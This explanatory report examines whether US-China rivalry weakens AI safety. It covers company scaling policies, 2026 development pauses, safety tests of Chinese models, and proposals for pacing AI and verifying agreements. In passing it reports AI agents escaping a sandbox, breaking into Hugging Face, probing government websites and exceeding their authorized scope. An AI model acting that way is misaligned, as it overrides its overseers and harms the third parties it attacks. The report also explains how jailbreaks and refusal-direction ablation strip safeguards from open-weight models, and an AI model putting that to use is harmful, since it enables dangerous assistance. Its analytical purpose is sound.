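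Anthropic's old pledge always had exceptions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a broader footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards than it did under the old pledge, and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

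Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to work on safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely, so Anthropic was preparing for competitive pressure it expected, not reporting that a careless rival had already forced the change.

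The policy names neither China nor any rival company. But an appendix, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still lists, sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. Two of its promises concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
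- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building such a model, and one of the rivals is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. The careless rival could just as well be American as Chinese. New American models have usually overtaken the leader before Chinese ones could catch up, so American rivals are likely to be the first to erase any clear lead Anthropic has.

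#### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version: it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, for example, considers it currently impossible to protect a model against the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic connects the political climate with governments' wish to make their AI industries competitive, but none of its reasons is simply that a rival was moving faster.

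Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the changes were mainly meant to correct design flaws. If a model had reached the next danger level, the old policy would have required security that he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, potentially for years. That gave the company an incentive not to conclude that a model had reached the level.

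Competition still matters to Karnofsky's argument. He thinks such a pause might make sense if the rest of the industry behaved similarly, but he doesn't find that plausible. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition was probably one of several reasons for the change, but it is unclear from the executive's remark whether he meant American or Chinese competitors.

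#### What changed in practice?

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, it had promised to protect its models from theft by most state hackers, but now only recommends that the whole industry do this. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause.

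Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models that it uses only internally, and sets itself public safety goals. It mostly grades its own progress, so outsiders have to take some of the results on trust. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), nearly three months early. The goal was for the system to match the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding jailbreaks.

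In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

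OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

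The idea behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 for strength, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. OpenAI could go down to 31 and still be more protective than its rival. Only its own judgement about the overall risk would stop it. Another developer with a similar clause could then point to OpenAI's decision and lower its safeguards too.

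OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and does not mention China. Yet a Chinese open-weight model could easily trigger it, because users can remove its safeguards. OpenAI has promised to disclose any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least find out if that happens.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

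Shorter reviews would be a change in practice, and one would expect them in a race. But OpenAI had also introduced automated tests, which may have saved time, and its closest competitors in April 2025 were mostly American. The reports are therefore better evidence that OpenAI was hurrying than that it was hurrying because of China.

### The White House's argument against binding rules

The Trump administration cites the rivalry between countries much more openly than the companies' safety policies do. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which names China, calls AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy". In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order says the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win. It doesn't name the adversaries, but a few weeks earlier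 Trump had warned that China would easily catch up unless one federal standard replaced the states' rules.

In the order, the administration also argues that 50 different sets of state rules would be hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, which would be true even if China had no AI industry. Still, these documents are the clearest American examples of a government citing rivalry with another country as a reason for fewer rules.

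Qian examined China's advantages that people cite when they warn against slowing down, including its researchers, electricity and data. She thinks none of these would let China pull ahead during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. If she is right, competition with China is a weak reason to reject a precaution that delays development by a few weeks. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

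Despite concerns about competition, California, New York and the European Union have moved to require by law that frontier developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, so the company cannot base all its safety decisions on what its competitors do. In September 2026 the White House persuaded several leading American companies to sign a voluntary accord on policing their own models.

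### The pauses of 2026

American companies voluntarily delayed their strongest models several times after OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, so competition has not made caution impossible.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | The escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox |
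| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General releases of new advanced models, and early training of its next model, from November to January | Time to improve safety and security |

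Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, so that delay was short. News agencies disagreed about what led to the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past internet controls during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters attributed the news about GPT-6.1 Astra to The Wall Street Journal.

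OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A company has an interest in describing its caution as a sacrifice, but shelving a finished model does mean giving up sales, at least for a time.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much compute. A company short of chips loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers. Public warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees had also put pressure on OpenAI.

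Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to an emergency, because Amodei called the six extra weeks a proactive step rather than a reaction to a particular security or safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company is using the time to move engineers to safety projects and set up computers that better protect its models against theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic announced these measures 11 days after its stock market debut, when its value had already fallen from 2 trillion dollars to about 1.3 trillion.

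Anthropic did all this nine months after dropping its pause pledge. A company can therefore act more or less cautiously than its written policy suggests. The delay was also limited, since Anthropic had kept releasing new models during the autumn.

### What tests of Chinese models show

By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, according to Anthropic. None had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The count would miss tests that a laboratory ran privately or showed only to regulators, and it predates DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. But when a laboratory publishes no results, outsiders can't check its tests and have a harder time holding it to its promises.

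In 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, used a common jailbreaking technique to send overtly malicious requests to DeepSeek's R1-0528 and to American reference models. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but its meaning is narrower than it may seem:

- Complying with a request is not the same as giving useful help. A model can agree to explain how to make a weapon and get the chemistry wrong.
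- The American companies may have trained their models to resist this particular technique. A newer one might have produced a smaller gap.
- R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so its score can't be applied to the Chinese models of late 2026.

The problem was not confined to DeepSeek. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic cites the assessment but gives no percentages, so its account doesn't show whether Kimi K2.5 did better than R1-0528.

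Chinese companies can make their own services safer than the models those services use. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o, and said that adding its risk control system raised the model's safety to a higher standard. People who download R1 get the model without that system.

### Why users can remove safeguards from open-weight models

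A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer adjusted its parameters during post-training to make refusals more probable. Anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. By training the model on a fairly small set of examples in which it answers such requests, a user can undo much of the safety training at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

Some methods need no further training examples of that kind. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, x. The researchers compared the average lists for harmful and harmless requests and used the difference to find a direction, r, that was linked to refusing. They then removed that direction from each list:

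x′ = x − (x · r)r,

where r has length 1 and x · r measures how strongly the refusal direction is present. In a simplified case with two numbers, let x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0). Then x · r = 3 and x′ = (0, 4). The part linked to refusal has gone and the rest is unchanged. The models then stopped refusing most harmful requests but kept nearly all their other abilities.

The developer of a closed model can also screen requests and answers with separate programs, suspend suspicious accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can do the same on its own website, but it cannot control copies on other people's computers or recall them if someone discovers a dangerous ability after publication.

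A better precaution is to keep the model from learning the dangerous ability. For instance, developers can leave some material on biological weapons out of the training data. This is much harder for hacking, because a model that can find and fix software faults has learned most of what an attacker needs.

The safeguards on American open-weight models can be removed too. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for High capability. Any developer could run such a test. Unlike a count of refusals, it shows how much harm a model could do once its safeguards are gone.

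The risk from open weights grows as the models improve. GLM-5.3 can build a complete cyberattack tool, and users can train the model further to remove any refusals. Anthropic could limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, which has a similar ability, but Z.ai gave up that option when it published GLM-5.3's weights.

### Chinese rules and frameworks

China has had binding national rules for generative AI since 15 August 2023, while the United States has no general federal law on AI safety. The Chinese rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. They also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

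A technical standard from February 2024 shows what regulators look for. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven other people's rights, and two reliability in specialized uses such as medicine. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

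These tests are demanding, and Chinese companies cannot skip them to release a model sooner. But the tests are mostly about content. A model could pass by refusing to discuss banned political subjects and still help with a cyberattack when jailbroken, so China's rules don't contradict CAISI's findings.

The main Chinese document on catastrophic risk is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published in July 2025. It covers loss of control over AI and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that a model should not cross. This approach closely resembles the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

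Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested leading models against these lines. It reported that none had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Chinese researchers therefore have the concepts and methods to test for catastrophic risks, but the framework is voluntary, so companies can choose whether to use them.

| Rule or commitment | Binding? | What it mainly addresses |
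|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Yes | Content, discrimination and users' rights |
| Labelling rules for AI-generated material, 2025 | Yes | Deception |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025 | No | Catastrophic risk |
| Safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, 2024 | No | General safety testing, security and transparency |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | No | International cooperation, including risk testing |

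DeepSeek was among the 17 companies, whose promises included testing their models for safety and being more open about their capabilities. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, had also signed international commitments that explicitly cover severe risks, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in Seoul in May 2024. Few evaluations were published in 2025, which suggests that Chinese companies' promises had not yet changed much that outsiders could see. The Global Times commentary by a Fudan University scholar presents the 2025 action plan as evidence of Chinese goodwill. The plan does propose sharing information about risks, but as a diplomatic proposal it does not oblige any laboratory to test its models.

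### Is competition the cause?

Showing that the rivalry weakened safety requires knowing what the companies would have done without it. The evidence seldom allows that comparison, and most of what happened has other explanations.

In the United States, the most obvious pressure on safety practice is domestic competition, since Anthropic's policy on competitors would apply to OpenAI and Google even if there were no Chinese developers. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Domestic regulation could relieve that pressure without an agreement with Beijing, unless fear of China prevents the regulation.

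Small staffs and different legal duties may explain much of Chinese companies' safety practice. Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. A company that size may have nobody to spare for a months-long study of biological risks, even if it is in no hurry to catch up with America. Chinese regulators also ask mainly about content, so DeepSeek's safety work would naturally start there. Neither the count of published evaluations nor CAISI's jailbreak test is evidence that a Chinese company skipped precautions to catch up with an American one.

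Competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls commercial pressure towards lower standards "very real" but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is judging his own strategy, but his account has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy.

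thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them is a poor exchange for a faster race. The copied frameworks can't settle this, because they show that companies adopted similar rules, not that the rules are strong enough.

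Anthropic predicts that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate. It cites this risk in arguing for export controls to keep China further behind. The Fudan scholar instead blames the American wish to stay ahead, and warns against withholding safety knowledge for competitive reasons. Both predict that safety would benefit from the policy their own side already prefers.

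The events of 2026 don't fit a simple version of Anthropic's prediction. Kimi K3 appeared in July and alarmed Washington, yet American companies became more cautious over the following months. The attack on Hugging Face, a visible accident, probably explains that caution better than anything China did, though the companies might have slowed down even more without Chinese competition.

The rivalry with China may matter most by limiting how much American companies will slow down for safety. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't show what the company would do if a precaution took long enough for a Chinese developer to overtake it, because even the lowest of the common estimates puts the American lead at about four months.

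## Could the two countries limit the race?

The United States could probably slow down for a few months without China's agreement, because American developers are ahead. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has publicly promised to limit what its companies build. A limit on training would need inspections that both governments have reasons to refuse.

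### Using a lead as time for safety

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development to leave time for safety work. Amodei (2026) proposed it in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a large group of models could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet.

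When other people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or hacking. He thinks today's models can. Under his proposal, companies would keep training new models but take longer to make each one safe. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
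2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

China limits how far the second step can go. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers who haven't slowed down will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft,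 and measures against unauthorized distillation.

Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. But *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical blog post from Freedom Bunker, reports that in a second essay in November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Democracies acting alone could therefore not gain a year or two unless their lead grew.

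### What would a three-month slowdown cost?

If American developers are seven months ahead and make no progress for three months while Chinese developers continue at their usual speed, the American lead shrinks to four months. It would shrink by the same amount if the American developers worked at half speed for six months.

Chinese developers might progress faster than usual, because a rival that has stopped advancing is easier to copy, or slower, because they would have no new American models to learn from. The true lead could also be longer or shorter than seven months. The table shows how many months of lead would remain.

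| True lead before the slowdown | China makes 2 months' progress | China makes 3 months' progress | China makes 5 months' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1 | −1 (China leads) |
| 7 months | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 months | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Four months is at the low end of common estimates. The nine-month estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which adds two months to Epoch AI's average of seven because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

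ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to set the United States back less than many people think. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that 16 times as much compute should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. If Chinese developers depend that heavily on American models, their progress should slow when American models stop improving. The estimate is uncertain because there is little direct evidence of how much distillation contributes. Chinese progress might also slow too late to matter in a short slowdown, since a developer seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to learn from.

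How much of their lead American companies would lose also depends on how they slow down. A 13-month lead from 16 times as much compute, or four doublings, works out at a little over three months per doubling. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months of their lead but still have eight times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. If that ratio then stayed the same, the lead would stop shrinking.

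Complete halts are different because each one uses up more of the lead. If American developers halted for three months every year and otherwise kept pace with China, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months after the first year and one month after the second. After the third, China would be two months ahead.

Companies could also keep building models but release them later. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the real gap, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. Later releases would give testers more time before the public could use a model, but they aren't pacing, because they wouldn't slow the growth of AI's abilities inside the companies.

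### Is any lead large enough?

Qian objects that people who want a larger lead before slowing down have no number in mind, and that in practice their answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei's wording supports her, since he wants a lead "as large as possible", which doesn't specify how large it must be before slowing down.

She thinks people keep changing the goal because they fear China's other advantages, although none of those advantages would let China pull ahead during a slowdown. More electricity cannot replace missing chips, and even a real brain drain would have little effect on frontier models in so short a time.

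China has no great advantage in data either. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western text. Progress increasingly depends on post-training, which needs specialized data. Qian cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. Widespread adoption of AI could make China richer, but Qian argues that people confuse it with progress at the frontier.

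Her case is convincing for a slowdown of a few months. American companies would also still be free to adopt existing models while laboratories worked on safety. Her points about talent and electricity would be weaker if a slowdown lasted for years, because China could use the time to train researchers and build chip factories.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities an American lead should cover, how long it should last, and how China would react if that lead were overwhelming.

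Amodei replies that developers with a close rival have no time for caution. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were level, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead. If the United States instead led by two years, he suggested, developers could use six months of that lead to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. In it, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, though greater enmity between the rivals cancels some of the benefit.

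Amodei and Qian can both be right, because a country may need some lead to slow down safely and already have enough for a short slowdown. The American government could set thresholds in advance, for example by slowing development whenever the lead exceeded six months and ending the slowdown if the lead fell below four. But it would first have to choose a way to measure the lead. Current estimates range from four to ten months, so opponents of a slowdown could always cite one below the six-month threshold.

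### Do chip controls make an agreement easier?

Export controls can give the United States more time. By the arithmetic above, a control that halved China's compute would add about three months to the American lead. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI.

The United States cannot fully use the same control for both purposes, however, because selling the chips gives up the extra time. Amodei favours keeping the time, and his second essay calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres. Trump said on 20 November that restrictions on advanced chips would stay, but he left open the sale of older ones, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit,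 signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Controls also make Chinese officials more suspicious of American safety proposals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes an earlier Global Times article that called Amodei's first essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The charge is partly true, because Amodei openly wants to keep China behind. He says this would make room for safety, but a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the controls would end once American models were safe.

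The latest US rule, which restricts rented chips, was badly timed for cooperation. The United States issued it on 16 November, and it took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety at the meeting, so the controls have not prevented talks.

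Export controls may make a later agreement harder to verify. Sellers have records of chips that enter a country legally, but smugglers try to leave none. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is so large that it could hide many training runs. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign governments would find harder to count. Controls make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, but probably make it harder for the two countries to agree on limits.

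### What have the governments agreed?

The dialogue dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced it as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement.

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the main points quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), officials would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

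The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". But according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the American side had chosen.

Xi and Trump also described the purpose differently. Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

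Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan covers relations in general, and China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That would be the meeting's most important result, but the Chinese reports don't mention it, so it needs better confirmation.

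The only promise with a date was another exchange by November. According to The Korea Times, this probably meant the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the exchange was part of a meeting that The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports lasted an hour and also covered trade and other matters. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

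Trump's view of the contest has barely changed. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins". The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by Global Times, concludes that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

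### Possible agreements, from easier to harder

#### Incident hotlines

A hotline is the easiest step, because each government decides what to tell the other. It would be most useful if escaped AI agents from one country attacked something in the other. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an attack by the American government. An early call could have prevented retaliation.

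Officials would have to check that the caller was telling the truth, since a government could blame a deliberate attack on runaway AI. Records of what the agents did would be good evidence, but they could also reveal an unreleased model's abilities and the software flaws it had used, which the other country could exploit if nobody had fixed them yet. Washington might keep quiet for that reason, and Beijing might not want to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of a model. The White House's description of the new channel doesn't define an incident or give a deadline for reporting one.

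#### Shared safety tests

The two countries could also compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* suggests exchanging methods for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War. The Center for American Progress (2026) wants U.S. and Chinese officials, despite their distrust of each other, to discuss the danger of losing control of advanced models.

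The two sides would have to check that each other's tests were honest and thorough before relying on the results. American testers can already download most leading Chinese models, but Chinese testers would need American companies' permission to test unreleased closed models. Detailed results could also show how to get round a model's safeguards, and test questions about weapons could themselves be dangerous. Washington might fear giving China useful knowledge, while Beijing might fear that the United States would use bad results to justify banning Chinese models.

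Each country could avoid some of these problems by testing its own models and sharing only its general methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" and thinks binding agreements are probably not possible at present. But this approach wouldn't stop a country from releasing a model that had failed that country's own tests.

#### Limits on particular uses

Governments could agree not to use AI for certain purposes, even if they kept building more capable models. Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

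Inspectors could hardly verify such a promise without examining the software that controls nuclear forces, which is among the most secret either country has. But neither government wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep the promise even if nobody checks.

A ban on AI cyberattacks against power grids would be harder to maintain, because a country could gain by breaking it. Investigators would have to find out who was behind an attack and whether AI had carried it out. To prove its case, the victim might have to reveal how it monitors foreign hackers. Both militaries might also want to keep the option of using such attacks in a war.

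#### Verified limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current AI. The agreement would cap the number of operations used in training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips.

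Chips are practical to inspect because large training runs need so many of them. Suppose the two countries limited each training run to 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer with 10,000 chips would reach that limit in 34 days, and one with 2,000 chips in 170 days, if each chip averaged the 340 trillion operations a second that DeepSeek's chips did in training V3. A cheat could use fewer chips to avoid attention, but the run would take longer. If inspectors had an even chance of noticing a secret run each month, a one-month run would go unnoticed half the time, and a six-month run less than 2 per cent of the time.

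Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which could look like ordinary work for customers. The limit would have to fall as training became more efficient, which DeepSeek says happened between V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash. Limits on research would be even harder to check, because a few researchers can test many ideas on a small number of chips.

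Diario TI reports that Amodei, in his second essay, prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. An agency could block a model that became much more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. Capability limits handle efficiency gains better than compute limits do, and they work well inside one country, where the agency can demand access. They would be harder to apply between rivals, because foreign inspectors would have to test the most advanced models before release.

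Either kind of inspection could expose secrets. Inspectors might learn where data centres are, which would help a country plan sabotage, or see training methods, customers' data and even a model's parameters. Ideally, a device would confirm how much work a chip had done without revealing what the work was. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Washington think tank CNAS argue in *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust* that agreements with China need verification. The CNAS podcast *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026) discusses the technology needed for verification and how hard it would be to build.

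R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but not sign anything. It warns that a country could leave an agreement and build freely while others were still bound, or stay in it and secretly cheat. Its example of the first danger is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. But battleships took years to build, in shipyards that spies could watch. A country that left an AI agreement might need only months to train a better model, so its rivals would have less time to respond.

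The two sides would also struggle to agree on terms. Setting the same limit for both countries would let Chinese developers catch up with American ones, which Washington says it won't accept. A freeze at each country's current level would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have little reason to sign. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who suggests "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. China would probably want something in return for giving up more.

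Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer. It could sell China a fixed number, fitted with devices that report their location, if China let inspectors check how developers used them. Nvidia's new tracking technology might help, and inspectors could count these chips more easily than smuggled ones. But the United States would have to give up some of the controls that Amodei and Trump want to keep, and China would have to let foreigners monitor chips inside its data centres.
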